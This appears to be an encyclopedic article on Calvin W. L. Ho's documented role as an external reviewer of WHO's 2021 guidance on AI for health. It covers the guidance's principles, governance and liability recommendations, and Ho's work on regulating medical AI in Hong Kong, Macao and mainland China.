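# Calvin W. L. Ho and the WHO guidance on AI for health

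## What Ho did in the making of the 2021 guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) lists Calvin W. L. Ho, a scholar of health law and bioethics, as an external reviewer of *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, the guidance it issued on 28 June 2021. The guidance advises governments, technology companies and health services on using software that learns from data in medicine and public health. External reviewers were outsiders whom WHO asked to comment on the draft, and the acknowledgements give Ho's affiliation as the University of Hong Kong. People sometimes describe him as one of the experts behind the guidance, but he is not among the members of the WHO Expert Group on Ethics and Governance of AI for Health, on whose collective views it rests. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, reissued the guidance under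 the same title in 2022, with the same listing for Ho.

Ho is now an associate professor in the law school of Monash University in Australia, where he works on global health law, medical ethics and the regulation of new health technologies, including AI. He practised law in London and Singapore, then taught at the National University of Singapore's Centre for Biomedical Ethics. He then moved to the University of Hong Kong, where he co-directed the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law.

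### From appointment to publication

WHO began work on the subject before it formed the Expert Group. In 2017 it held an international consultation with a partner centre at the University of Miami, led by the bioethicist Kenneth Goodman, and a symposium followed at the World Congress of Bioethics in Bangalore in December 2018. WHO says the Director-General appointed the group in September 2019, bringing together specialists in ethics, digital technology, law and human rights with experts from health ministries. According to WHO's *Big data and artificial intelligence*, their mandate was to identify the ethical challenges, develop guiding principles and a governance framework, and make recommendations to governments, companies and health providers.

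Work on the guidance began at a wider meeting on 2–4 October 2019. Participants from government, universities, civil society and industry discussed uses of AI in drug discovery, clinical medicine and public health, and advised on the guidance's format and content. WHO's account of the meeting names no participant other than WHO itself, so it doesn't show whether Ho attended.

Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics co-chaired the Expert Group and oversaw the drafting. Rohit Malpani, a consultant based in France, was the lead writer. Andreas Reis of the health ethics unit and Sameer Pujari of the digital health department led the project within WHO. During its deliberations, the group also prepared interim guidance on the phone apps that governments were using to trace contacts of people with COVID-19.

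A full draft went to the Focus Group on AI for Health, a joint ITU and WHO body that works on evaluation standards, for its online meeting of 27–29 January 2021. The text was some months old by then. In the cover note to WHO's *Draft Guidance document* (2021), Reis and Pujari asked for early feedback by 30 November 2020, and one of the checklists is dated 3 November. They particularly wanted programmers to comment on the checklist for AI developers. They also invited the leaders of the focus group's topic groups to try applying the principles and checklists to their own documents.

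The text changed a good deal between that draft and publication. The draft had ten sections and placed the ethical principles seventh, after long accounts of the challenges and risks. The final version has nine sections and places the six principles fifth, ahead of the challenges. Its table of contents lists parts on climate change and on biases that stem from who develops AI, neither of which appears in the draft's. The final version also omits a part on "bills of rights" and replaces the three checklists with a single annex of "considerations" for developers, health ministries and care providers.

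The Expert Group, the focus group's members, WHO's own staff or the external reviewers could have prompted these revisions. The acknowledgements do not match names to changes or date the external review, so comparing the two versions shows where the text changed but not who prompted the changes.

*Artificial Intelligence ‘Very Promising’ for Health, Says WHO* (Hoecklin, 2021) reported the guidance's release the same day. WHO describes eighteen months of deliberation, but the guidance came out 21 months after the group was appointed. WHO may have counted from a later date, since *Global health and big data* (2023), a commentary in the *South African Journal of Science*, dates its commitment to an eighteen-month process to 2020. The focus group's ethics working group presented the finished guidance to 127 participants at an online meeting in late September 2021, according to Fraunhofer HHI's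 *Ethics and governance of AI for health* (2021). The focus group approved the text as its own first deliverable in Berlin in June 2022, which led to ITU's reissue.

### The acknowledgements

WHO sorts the people it thanks into five categories. The reissue gives these numbers:

| Category | People named | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Group | 21 | Effy Vayena, Partha Majumder, Timo Minssen |
| Observers | 8 | staff of UNESCO, the OECD, the US Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Takeda |
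| External reviewers | 27 | Calvin Ho, Sara Gerke, three staff members of Privacy International |
| External presenters at expert meetings | 12 | speakers from Google, Tencent, *The Lancet* and Médecins Sans Frontières |
| WHO staff | 18 | Andreas Reis, Sameer Pujari, Rohit Malpani |

WHO's original 2021 guidance lists the same 21 group members and 27 reviewers, with a few different affiliations, and also names Ho as a reviewer. The later ITU text says in its executive summary that the Expert Group had 20 experts, although its list contains 21. WHO repeated the figure of 20 in 2024, again beside a list of 21, and has not explained the difference in either text. The mismatch does not support the claim that Ho was a member, because the lists contain more names than the stated number and so give no sign that a name is missing.

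The categories are a rough guide to influence. The Expert Group had the most formal authority, since its members analysed the issues and recommended the policies and principles that WHO then issued. Malpani and the WHO officials who led the project influenced the guidance more directly through its wording, because they wrote and edited the text. Presenters spoke at the expert meetings and could shape what the members knew about a topic, but the acknowledgements don't indicate that they had a say over the wording. The observers' title suggests that they followed the discussions but didn't help decide the conclusions, which would make sense for officials of a regulator or another international body.

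An external reviewer comments on a text that others have planned and written. The reviewer can correct a legal error, point out a missing problem or object to a recommendation, and a good objection may change a document more than months of attending meetings. But others decide whether to accept the comments. Reviewers' contributions can range from a few marginal notes to a detailed critique, and a list of names does not show who contributed what.

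Ho was one of 27 reviewers. Ten, including Ho, had university affiliations, and eight came from organisations that campaign on rights, privacy or access to health care. The others included people from the European Medicines Agency, the World Medical Association, the International Council of Nurses and the health-app company Ada Health. Given his background, Ho could plausibly have had most to offer on medical law and regulation, but several other reviewers had similar expertise.

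A third of the Expert Group worked in Asia, so the guidance did not depend on Ho for an Asian perspective either. Majumder, one of the two chairs, worked in India, as did Roli Mathur of the Indian Council of Medical Research. Arisa Ema came from a research centre in Japan, Yi Zeng from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Najeeb Al Shorbaji from Jordan. Two members were based in Singapore: Malavika Jayaram of Digital Asia Hub and Tze Yun Leong of the National University of Singapore, where Ho had taught. Ho was the only person from Hong Kong in any of the five categories, so he may have had knowledge of that jurisdiction which the others lacked, but it is not known whether he used it in his review.

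### Reviewers who left a record

More can be known about reviewers who publish, such as Privacy International, a British organisation that campaigns against surveillance and the misuse of personal data. Three of its staff are on the list: Eva Blum-Dumontet, Tomaso Falchetta and Alexandrine Pirlot de Corbion. A month after the release, it published *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*, which discloses at the start that WHO had asked the organisation to review the guidance.

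The analysis compares the final text with positions that Privacy International had taken elsewhere. For example, the organisation had urged the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to require a human-rights approach to every use of AI, and it welcomed WHO's decision to start from human-rights law. It also pointed to two places where the guidance cites its research, on targeted messaging and on monopoly power. Those citations are evidence of its influence, although they may have been in the draft before its staff saw it. It publicly objected, among other things, that WHO had not challenged the assumption that AI makes health systems more efficient.

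WHO thanked Privacy International for its help, but the organisation was partly dissatisfied with the published guidance. A reviewer's name in the acknowledgements therefore does not show that the reviewer endorsed everything in the guidance. The same caution applies to Ho. Privacy International's analysis covers only the published version and does not reproduce what its staff told WHO about the draft.

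The available evidence does not show whether Ho changed the guidance, or how significantly. WHO does not credit him with any particular passage, his profiles at Monash and Hong Kong do not mention a contribution to the text, and no published record of his comments on the draft has surfaced. Some other contributors' work is easier to identify. The University of Copenhagen's research database, for example, has a separate entry for a one-page case study on informed consent, which appears on page 48 of WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021), but there is no comparable entry for Ho.

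The two profiles also suggest that he did not belong to the Expert Group. Both describe his work for WHO in detail, but neither mentions membership, which a member's university tends to record. For example, Minssen, a law professor at Copenhagen, is on WHO's list of members. The Copenhagen database notes that he contributed as a member of the Expert Group to Malpani, Reis and colleagues' *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, the group's later guidance on generative AI.

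That later guidance does not acknowledge Ho. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) deals with large multi-modal models, systems that can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. It lists the same 21 Expert Group members as the 2021 guidance. WHO used only eight external reviewers, including I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard, who had been a presenter in the first round. Pirlot de Corbion was the only one of the original 27 reviewers to return, so Ho's absence is unremarkable, but it confines his documented part in the group's guidance to the 2021 text.

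### Ho's other work for WHO

Ho has had a substantial role at WHO in other fields. His profiles list him as an author of its guidelines on ethical issues in public health surveillance, the monitoring of disease across a population. WHO (2017) describes those 17 guidelines as the first international framework of their kind. He has also been an expert consultant to WHO, and in Singapore he co-headed a WHO Collaborating Centre on Bioethics, an outside institution that supports WHO's work. The biography at his former university, the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *Dr. Calvin Wai-Loon HO*, also lists a competitive WHO grant in 2021 to compare digital public health measures in India and China, and an article on AI in health insurance that he and two co-authors published in WHO's *Bulletin* in 2020, while the Expert Group was at work.

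In January 2023, a year and a half after the AI guidance appeared, Ho became co-chair of a WHO expert panel on infodemic management and social listening, a post he still holds. His fellow chair is Isabella Ballalai of Brazil, according to Monash University's *Monash Law Expert Co-Leads WHO Panel on Infodemic Management*. An infodemic is a flood of information, some of it false, that accompanies a health emergency. Social listening means collecting and analysing what people post and ask about health, on social media and elsewhere, to understand their worries. The panel has produced ethics guidance for health authorities and researchers who do this work.

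This may have caused the confusion, because a short biography that mentions a WHO expert group, ethics guidance and research on AI is easy to misread as a reference to the AI group, especially when the AI guidance does name him. Another possible cause is that Ho has belonged to WHO's working group on ethics and COVID-19 since 2020, according to his Monash profile. In April 2023 WHO renamed it the "Expert Group on ethics & governance of infectious disease outbreaks and other emergencies", a title that begins almost exactly like the AI group's. Ho also wrote an article with Malpani, the guidance's lead writer, in 2022, after the guidance was published. Any of these could have led someone to list Ho as a member of the AI group instead of a reviewer, though none has been shown to be the source of the mistake.

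## What the 2021 guidance asks for

The 2021 guidance is non-binding advice, meant mainly for ministries of health. ITU classes its reissue of the guidance as "informative", meaning that it contains no mandatory provisions. Some of what WHO recommends is nevertheless compulsory in many countries under treaties or national law. Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, and more than 100 countries already had data protection laws when the guidance came out.

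The guidance sets out six ethical principles, followed by 47 numbered recommendations on design, liability and governance. The Expert Group reached consensus on the principles and based them on familiar rules of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, treat people fairly and respect their choices. WHO defines a principle as "a statement of a duty or a responsibility", so each one should require somebody to do something.

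### The six principles

The guidance's first principle is to protect autonomy. WHO writes that "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions", although the executive summary drops the word "full". Clinicians must be able to override an AI system, and designers can help by having it rank several options instead of giving a single answer. Oversight can vary with the risk, but it has to be "meaningful". Patients' autonomy also requires privacy and informed consent. Consent is valid only if people can refuse without losing essential services and nobody offers them inducements to agree.

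"Full control" is hard to reconcile with a later passage, where the Expert Group accepts that leaving specific, well-defined decisions to AI "may be entirely justified" if compelling clinical evidence shows that AI does better than a human, since some patients would otherwise suffer avoidable harm. The two passages are consistent if control means the power to decide which tasks to hand over and to take them back. The text gives some support to this reading, because the Expert Group counts the choice of whether to use AI as a form of oversight and wants machine autonomy to be "intrinsically reversible".

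The principle of well-being, safety and the public interest requires developers to meet standards of safety, accuracy and efficacy before anyone uses the product. Funders, developers and users must then keep measuring its performance. Even an accurate product can do harm. For example, a cheap screening tool may find disease in people who have no access to treatment. A footnote in the ITU text quotes a message of 6 January 2021 from the International Council of Nurses about countries that withhold some endoscopic screening because surgery is scarce. The council's David Stewart was an external reviewer, so the footnote may be a rare case where a reviewer's comment is visible in the text.

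Under the principle of transparency, explainability and intelligibility, developers have to publish documentation of a product's assumptions and limits, the data behind it and how they built the model. They should test it in the settings where people will use it, and check whether the results differ by race, gender or age. They have to explain how it reaches its answers only "to the extent possible". The Expert Group did not want explanations to displace evidence. Doctors have often used treatments before anyone understood how they worked, and an explanation can mislead because these systems find associations that may not be causal. The group gives more weight to prospective trials, which test a product on new patients instead of old records.

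For responsibility and accountability, WHO relies on "human warranty", an idea also found in French bioethics law. Under it, clinicians, patients and designers agree on the points at which people will check the system during development and use. Anyone the system harms should have prompt redress, including compensation and a guarantee that the harm will not recur. Many people contribute to an AI product and each can blame the others, so the Expert Group suggests a model of collective responsibility, which holds everyone involved responsible, whatever they intended or could control.

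Inclusiveness and equity apply to who builds a product as well as who can use it. Companies and health services should hire people from varied backgrounds, involve future users in the design, and allow for the languages, devices and networks of poorer countries. Developers may need to oversample a minority in their data so that the product works equally well for that group. The guidance illustrates the danger of bias with a 2019 study of an algorithm widely used in US health care. The algorithm measured need by past spending, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The researchers estimated that this bias cut the number of Black patients receiving extra care by more than half.

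The last principle, that AI should be responsive and sustainable, mostly concerns what happens after launch. Users and developers should keep checking whether a product meets the need it was meant for, and institutions need a procedure for dealing with products that do not, which may mean withdrawing them. Health services should introduce only products they can maintain. Developers should limit energy use, and governments and companies should retrain staff and prepare for job losses.

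WHO does not rank the principles, although they can conflict. For example, collecting more data about a minority group may make a product fairer to its members but put their privacy at risk. WHO leaves such choices to a decision-making process that the people affected would consider fair.

### Predicting adolescent pregnancy in Argentina

In 2017 the province of Salta signed an agreement with Microsoft to use AI to prevent adolescent pregnancy and school dropout. The local government had surveyed adolescents in vulnerable communities about their age, ethnicity, country of origin, home (including whether the bathroom had hot water), and whether they were pregnant. Microsoft used these data to train an algorithm that was supposed to help officials identify which adolescents would become pregnant, with a claimed accuracy of 86%.

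Maria Paz Canales, an Expert Group member from the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, wrote the ITU text's account of the case. She reports two technical objections from local experts. First, the algorithm was tested on data almost identical to its training data. An algorithm can pass such a test by memorising cases it has already seen, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would perform on new people. Second, the survey could at best help to identify adolescents who were or had been pregnant. To predict future pregnancies, the developers would have needed data collected five or six years before them.

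The percentage would be a weak measure even without these faults. If 14% of a group become pregnant, a program that predicts "no" for everyone is right 86% of the time.

Better data would not have removed the ethical problems. Neither the adolescents nor their parents had consented to these sensitive predictions, which undermined their privacy and autonomy. They probably could not contest what officials did with the results, so accountability was weak. The predictions could also reinforce discrimination against already vulnerable groups. Canales argues that more openness about the data, the technical specifications and the hypothesis behind the model would have made the flaws easier to find. The principle of responsiveness is also relevant because, despite the criticism, the system was still in use in other Argentine provinces, and in Brazil and Colombia, when WHO published the guidance.

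Several of WHO's recommendations fit this case closely. A government that followed them would have assessed the system's likely effects on human rights before choosing it, included representatives of marginalised groups in the decision, and asked for evidence from a prospective trial.

### The seven areas of governance

Of the 47 recommendations, 33 concern governance, meaning the ways in which governments and other authorities steer health systems and make rules for them. ITU's text divides them into seven areas:

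| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Data | Pass data protection laws and fund independent authorities to enforce them; support community oversight, including indigenous peoples' control of their data |
| Control and benefit-sharing | Keep a public ownership interest in AI that governments and universities help to develop; consider prizes and direct funding in place of intellectual property rights |
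| Private sector | Regulate online health services outside the formal health system; make partnerships with companies transparent; consider licensing developers of high-risk AI |
| Public sector | Assess the impact of AI before choosing it and during use; disclose its uses and harms; give marginalised groups a part in decisions |
| Regulation | Require evidence from prospective randomised trials; require transparency about how products work; monitor them for bias once they are on the market |
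| Policy observatory and model legislation | WHO should work with other international bodies to identify good laws and policies, and consider drafting a model law |
| Global governance | Support international oversight; agree on a common plan among international agencies; make human rights a core obligation of global health bodies |

The recommendations on data are firmer than the reasoning behind them. WHO wants governments to protect a right to "meaningful informed consent", but the Expert Group argues that true consent is becoming infeasible because nobody can foresee every use of a large health dataset. It considers several remedies, such as "dynamic consent", which lets people revise their choices over time. Governments might also waive consent in the public interest, but whoever wants the waiver should have to show that requiring consent is blocking a benefit. The group warns that a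 medical benefit can always look more important than a "low risk" to privacy. It more firmly opposes letting people sell their health data, which it says would contravene several human rights standards and put pressure on the poor to sell.

Benefit-sharing is about who gains from data once others have it. The Mayo Clinic, a large US health system, signed agreements with 16 technology companies and took stakes in some of them. It shared de-identified patient data without asking or notifying the patients, and made none of the contracts public. WHO's recommendations would require data hubs to be transparent about such agreements and seek the widest possible public benefit from them.

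The Expert Group welcomes companies' own ethics codes but does not think they are enough. Doctors have a legal duty to put their patients' interests first and can face professional sanctions, while AI developers work for a company and its shareholders and have no comparable duty. Yet WHO asks companies only to "consider" licensing or certification for developers, a mild remedy for this gap.

The demand for randomised trials is among the strictest recommendations. The guidance acknowledges that trials are slow and expensive, and that their results may not hold for an algorithm that changes with new data. The annex therefore allows regulators to consider lighter checks before launch for some low-risk products.

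### Liability

WHO sets out how different liability rules might change people's behaviour, but does not choose one. If the law penalises doctors for following AI advice that proves wrong, they may use AI only to confirm what they already think. Without that penalty, they may use AI more widely and let it challenge their conclusions. Elsewhere the Expert Group warns of the opposite danger, "automation bias", in which clinicians accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny.

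A doctor's legal risk with AI depends largely on the standard of care, the level of practice that the law expects from a competent doctor. A doctor takes a risk by using AI while it falls outside that standard, but could be liable for not using it once the standard includes it. Hospitals could also be liable. They already have to check the credentials of the doctors they employ, and the law could impose a similar duty when they select AI.

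For an injured patient, the most useful claim might be one against the developer. Product liability is strict, so the patient need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. According to ITU's text, there are several obstacles:

- A court may treat an algorithm as a service instead of a product.
- An algorithm that learns in use may develop faults after its sale, and in many EU countries a developer with too little control over it may have a defence.
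- Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a manufacturer that gave the doctor adequate warnings can avoid liability, because the doctor's decision breaks the chain of causation.

Making developers pay for every error would also have a cost, since it could discourage them from using the most sophisticated techniques.

One way to avoid these problems is to compensate patients without finding anyone at fault. New Zealand does this for medical injuries. Patients receive government-funded compensation and give up the right to sue for damages, except in rare cases of reckless conduct. WHO says it should examine whether such funds would suit injuries from AI. The funds would need financing, but they could be especially valuable in poorer countries, where going to court may be too slow or expensive and the developer may have no local presence.

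The chapter's four recommendations are cautious by comparison. Three are tasks for WHO itself, such as helping countries evaluate their liability rules, and the other is for international agencies and professional societies to keep clinical guidelines up to date. The annex more directly tells ministries of health to adapt the rules to cover product liability, the personal liability of decision-makers and, where appropriate, an institution's liability for the acts of others.

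### Advice to developers, ministries and care providers

The annex restates much of this as practical steps, which WHO describes as a starting point. Developers should define who will use a product, for what purpose, and where it should not be used. They should reassess the risks at every stage, choose designs that favour privacy, and decide who will update the product and how often.

Ministries of health should first ask whether they need AI. They should compare its cost-effectiveness with that of older technology and avoid taking money from proven but underfunded treatments. Patients should be able to refuse AI. Ministries also have a duty to provide treatment when AI-based testing confirms a disease, which could cost a poor country far more than the software.

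Hospitals, doctors and nurses should check that a product improves on what they already have, state why it suits a particular situation, and review it regularly. If they cannot tell how it affects the risk to patients, they should not use it.

The annex does not always agree with the main text. It tells providers that the source code "should be fully disclosed", whereas the chapter on regulation says that regulators may ask for source code while taking account of proprietary rights, and that reading it line by line is "unlikely to be informative" compared with measuring performance. The regulation chapter is more persuasive, because a hospital that took the annex literally would have to reject many commercial products and would learn less from the code than from a good trial.

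### Does WHO take the benefits for granted?

Privacy International called the guidance thorough, but saw little evidence for the efficiency gains it thought WHO had assumed. It wanted heightened scrutiny of every application, including at least a human rights impact assessment, and wanted regulators to be ready to ban some uses. It also argued that ethical guidance cannot replace laws that are effectively enforced. Its research on public contracts had found that governments were becoming dependent on suppliers whose systems they could not oversee or modify.

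WHO already agreed on several of these points. The ITU text advises governments to ban or restrict AI that threatens human rights, and to require impact assessments by law, with independent audits and published results. It warns against "techno-optimism" and gives five reasons not to use a product: it may be unproven, unsuited to the available infrastructure, ethically troubling even when accurate, too expensive, or designed for a different population. It also describes an app for predicting acute kidney failure that gave two false alarms for every correct result and did not improve patient outcomes.

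Those warnings concern particular products. WHO starts from the view that AI in general "holds great promise", and explains that it discusses the risks to help AI fulfil that promise, not to discourage its use. The Expert Group also argues against excessive caution, saying that withholding a tool that demonstrably helps patients could be blameworthy. Privacy International's objection is therefore a fair criticism of WHO's starting point, but a less fair one of its advice.

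No direct reply from WHO has come to light. The closest is *Global health and big data*, which Kenneth Goodman of the Expert Group wrote with Malpani, Reis, Pujari and Sergio Litewka. They do not mention Privacy International, but they call the question of whether to use AI at all "fundamental" and say that WHO addressed it before the other challenges. They say WHO steered between "eager promotion and hyperbolic caution", and that AI can bring benefits only if it is unbiased, transparent and safe. This states conditions for the benefits but gives no evidence that they occur. They also accept that principles alone do not provide guidance and that legislation is necessary, which is close to Privacy International's view. The paper discloses that all five had ties to WHO, so they were not disinterested, although they wrote in a personal capacity.

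The same question arose at a research ethics forum in Cape Town in November 2022, with 87 participants from 31 countries. Shaw, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health*, report that participants approved of using AI to match patients in Zambia to their electronic records by the shape of their ears, but doubted whether AI was the right way to improve handwashing in an Indian hospital, where the project had led people to game the algorithm. The co-authors include Vayena and two other members of the Expert Group, so the paper is not an independent assessment of the guidance, but the examples show why the decision to use AI has to be made case by case.

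### Later guidance and uptake

In the 2021 guidance, WHO promised a report on regulation within the year. It was still preparing the report in May 2023 and published it that October. The larger addition was the guidance on large multi-modal models, published in early 2024. It contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and care providers, according to *Public health round-up* (2024), a news column in WHO's *Bulletin*.

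Large multi-modal models are hard to fit to the 2021 guidance, which tells designers to build systems for "well-defined tasks" and to specify the conditions for using them safely. These models can do things nobody explicitly programmed them to do, so their developers cannot list every medical use in advance. WHO's general position did not change. Its chief scientist, Jeremy Farrar, said that generative AI could improve health care only if those who develop, regulate and use it account fully for the risks.

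It is much less clear how far countries have used the guidance. Two years after the guidance was published, *Global health and big data* said that governments and industry still had to adopt it, and called for practical tools to help programmers and lawmakers apply the principles. Shaw and colleagues found the recommendations useful, but noted that research ethics committees differ in their power to question whether a project should use AI at all.

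Similar wording in a national law would not prove that the guidance influenced it, because the guidance may itself have drawn on national laws. France's provisions on human warranty, for example, were among the models the Expert Group considered. Showing that the guidance changed a country's rules would require a law or policy that cites it, or officials who say they relied on it. Such evidence from 2025 and 2026 is lacking, so WHO's later publications are better documented than any effect of the 2021 text on national law.

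## Ho's work on regulating medical AI in Asia

Ho's publications indicate his views on regulating medical AI in Asia, but they are not evidence of what he told WHO. Those closest in time to his review appeared in 2020. Any similarities between them and the 2021 guidance do not show that he influenced it, because other bodies were calling for much the same things. The OECD, for example, had adopted transparency and accountability as AI principles in 2019.

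### The articles from 2020

Ho, Ali and Caals (2020), in *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics*, examined the effects of health insurers using AI and very large, varied collections of data to predict what each customer will cost. An algorithm scores each person on whether their claims, relative to the premiums they pay, are likely to be higher or lower than average. Better scores could help an insurer allocate money more precisely. But the new scoring factors have also produced many small groups of insured people, and biases in the limited data on each group could penalise those who are already vulnerable. Linking the data more closely could also allow whoever controls them to monitor individuals. Ho and colleagues knew of no evidence at the time that finer scoring had led insurers to exclude high-risk people.

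Ho and colleagues start from the trust between an insurer and a customer, who each know things the other does not and so rely on each other's honesty. Privacy law supports this trust by giving customers some control over their data, but Ho and colleagues question whether control is enough once algorithms make the predictions. They regard an analysis as trustworthy if its users or a supervisory body can validate the result. Validation is easier to achieve than a full explanation of how the algorithm works, and it gives regulators something definite to check.

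They make four proposals:

- Legislators should set binding standards for the use of data and for automated decisions.
- Insurers should follow clear rules on what information they may use. In the United States, for example, the Affordable Care Act allows only five factors in setting premiums, including age, location and tobacco use.
- People should help decide how insurers obtain and combine data about them.
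- Insurers, regulators and policymakers should work together on a common platform to make the analytics more transparent and accurate.

The legal standards may protect customers less than the article suggests. Ho and colleagues say that EU data protection law would not let an insurer refuse a claim solely because of an algorithm's output. Yet the exceptions they list include decisions that are necessary for a contract or have the person's explicit consent, and an insurer might rely on either. They do call the law only a baseline. They say less about how regulators would stay independent of the companies they work with on the platform.

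The article's legal examples are European and American, so its main connection to Asia is that two of its three authors worked in Hong Kong and Singapore. Ho wrote another article that year, *Heralding the digitalization of life in post-pandemic East Asian societies*, with Caals and Haihong Zhang. It considers how the region's experience of the COVID-19 pandemic was encouraging digitalization well beyond public health. During the pandemic, authorities there used thermal cameras and digital tracing to find people at risk, and chatbots took over some care from hospitals.

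After WHO published the guidance, Ho and Caals (2022) defined digitalization in *The International Pandemic Preparedness Treaty and an Emerging Digital Divide* as the value that tools such as AI add to health care, public health and wider social goals. They described very different experiences across Asia. Hong Kong and Singapore began with contact-tracing tools and later added functions such as vaccination certificates. In mainland China, provinces often did not recognise each other's health apps, and national guidelines were later issued to harmonise them. India had at least 50 COVID-19 apps, and a state court ruled that public health agencies had no legal authority to share data from the main tracing app. Ho and Caals thought none of these systems had integrated the tools well into its pandemic plans in the first year.

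### The Greater Bay Area

The same problem of recognition arises on a larger scale in the Greater Bay Area, made up of Hong Kong, Macao and nine mainland cities in Guangdong province. People increasingly work and seek treatment across its internal borders, but *Cross-jurisdictional access to innovative drugs and devices* (2026) points out that the three parts have separate legal systems, customs territories and regulators.

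Ho studied the region as part of a team. The University of Hong Kong's grant record, *Regulatory Governance of AI in Medicine in the Greater Bay Area*, lists the neurosurgeon Gilberto Leung as principal investigator, with Ho, Li Du of the University of Macau and Ji Ping, who works in Shenzhen, among the co-investigators. The project ran from November 2022 to October 2024. Its members also met publicly in Hong Kong in May 2023. The programme, published by the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law (2023), lists Ho as opening a symposium on governing medical AI after talks by Du on AI in genetic testing and by Zhang on mainland data protection and ethics review.

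Mainland China has no single law on AI. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it has rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Medical software also falls under device law, which the National Medical Products Administration applies. Most medical AI belongs in Class II or Class III, the highest-risk class. *China's digital therapeutics and AI in health care* explains that software usually goes into Class III if it supports decisions such as treatment planning and its algorithm is still immature. Software that only processes data for a doctor's reference usually goes into Class II.

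Other mainland authorities step in when a product uses sensitive data. According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), the National Health Commission intervenes when human genetic data is involved, and the Cyberspace Administration is among the bodies that oversee cybersecurity and data compliance. A draft law on medical devices would create a single national system for managing device data. Tian and Ning (2026), in *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China*, find the current rules on health information fragmented and poorly targeted.

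Hong Kong has relied on a voluntary system for medical devices since 2004. Lam Kam Chun Tommy, an engineer at the Department of Health, describes it in the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's May 2025 conference report. Makers and importers may apply to have a device listed, and since 2024 the department has had specific requirements for AI. It assesses whether the training data represent the intended patients by race, age and gender. If a device keeps learning in use, the applicant must explain how it will learn and have a way to restore an earlier version. Companies that do not apply do not have to meet these requirements, although other laws, such as those on radiation, cover some devices.

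Hong Kong's government plans to replace this system with a statutory one. In June 2024 it set up an office to prepare for a new regulator, the Hong Kong Centre for Medical Products Regulation, which in May 2025 was still expected to be a few years away. Public hospitals were already using AI to analyse about 2,000 chest X-rays a day. Under government guidance from April 2025, diagnostic uses of generative AI are high-risk and should have human oversight and a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet set standards.

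In the same report, Zhangyu Wang and Du explain how Macao regulates the data needed for AI in fertility treatment. Under its 2005 data protection law, researchers may not have to inform every person whose data they use if doing so would take disproportionate effort, and the authorities can approve transfers to places with weaker protection if there are sufficient safeguards. A 2023 law on assisted reproduction is stricter. It requires researchers to get a person's express written consent to see fertility data that could identify that person. The data protection bureau had issued no guidance on research with large health datasets, so researchers could not be sure how the rules applied to their work.

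### Why devices and data stop at the border

Approval in one part of the Greater Bay Area is not automatically valid in another. Until recently, a patient in Guangdong who needed a drug licensed in Hong Kong but not on the mainland would have had to travel for it or go without. The Hong Kong and Macao Medicine and Equipment Connect now provides a targeted exception for drugs and devices. The trade publication Medtech Insight reported one local expert's view that the region could give device makers a back door into China. If so, how strict Hong Kong's voluntary checks are also matters to the mainland.

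Health data are harder to move than devices, and developers need them both to train a system and to test whether it works on a new population. Wang and Du identify several obstacles on the mainland. Researchers have to obtain consent again if they want to use someone's personal information for a new purpose. Large exports of personal data require a security assessment. Hospitals may let outside researchers consult medical records on site or borrow them for up to three working days, but they are not allowed to store population health information on servers abroad. These rules make it difficult for a developer in Macao to combine its own records with those of a hospital in Guangzhou.

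Governments have tried to make transfers easier with standard contracts for sending personal data between the mainland cities and Hong Kong or Macao. Hong Kong's version was announced on 13 December 2023 (Digital Policy Office, 2024), and Macao's followed in September 2024. Under the Macao contract, recipients may not pass the data to anyone outside the Greater Bay Area, which would exclude overseas partners in medical AI research. Researchers must also still follow the separate rules on genetic data and medical records.

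The contracts have not solved the problem. MLex's *Hong Kong flags cross-border data hurdles for Greater Bay Area* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hong Kong's deputy justice secretary, Cheung Kwok-kwan, called differing data rules a major obstacle to building an AI model for legal services in the region. Health data are usually more sensitive than the data used in legal services.

Ho has written two works specifically on how Asia governs medical AI. He describes his 2024 chapter as an overview of the subject. Its title refers to "convergence" in the regulation of AI software as a medical device, meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. Convergence usually means that separate rules become more alike while each jurisdiction keeps its own law. This is a more modest aim than creating a single regional regulator, and standard contracts and equipment-sharing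 schemes could help achieve it.

His article *Governance of medical AI in the Greater Bay Area in Southern China* came out in 2025 and appears in the 2026 volume of *Policy Studies*, according to Monash University. Its subtitle is "regulatory rule of law and AI sovereignty". In ordinary usage, the rule of law in regulation means that regulators act under published, predictable rules that bind them too. AI sovereignty means a state's control over the data, computing power and models its AI depends on. Ho may define these terms more narrowly.

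Sovereignty and predictability, in their ordinary senses, conflict in mainland China's data rules. The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, finds that China's ambitions in AI are increasing the pressure to combine health data at home while reinforcing limits on access from abroad. The state tightly manages outsiders' access and decides it case by case, which gives the state control but makes it hard for developers to predict whether they will get permission. Wang and Du likewise criticise the approval procedures as cumbersome and opaque. China could make approval more predictable by publishing clear criteria, without giving up sovereignty over its data.

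Ho's other work with Leung from this period is more general. In June 2024, the *Asian Bioethics Review* published *Existing and Emerging Capabilities in the Governance of Medical AI*, a five-page letter by Leung, Song and Ho (2024).

### Choosing embryos in Hong Kong

Ho's chapter in the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's report is about one use of AI, selecting embryos for in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In IVF, clinics fertilise eggs in a laboratory and choose an embryo to transfer to the womb. Embryologists usually judge the embryos by their shape as they develop, which takes a lot of work. AI can instead select embryos from images, and companies advertise large gains. Wang and Du cite a claim by the Israeli company Fairtility that its product is 78% accurate, compared with 60% for embryologists.

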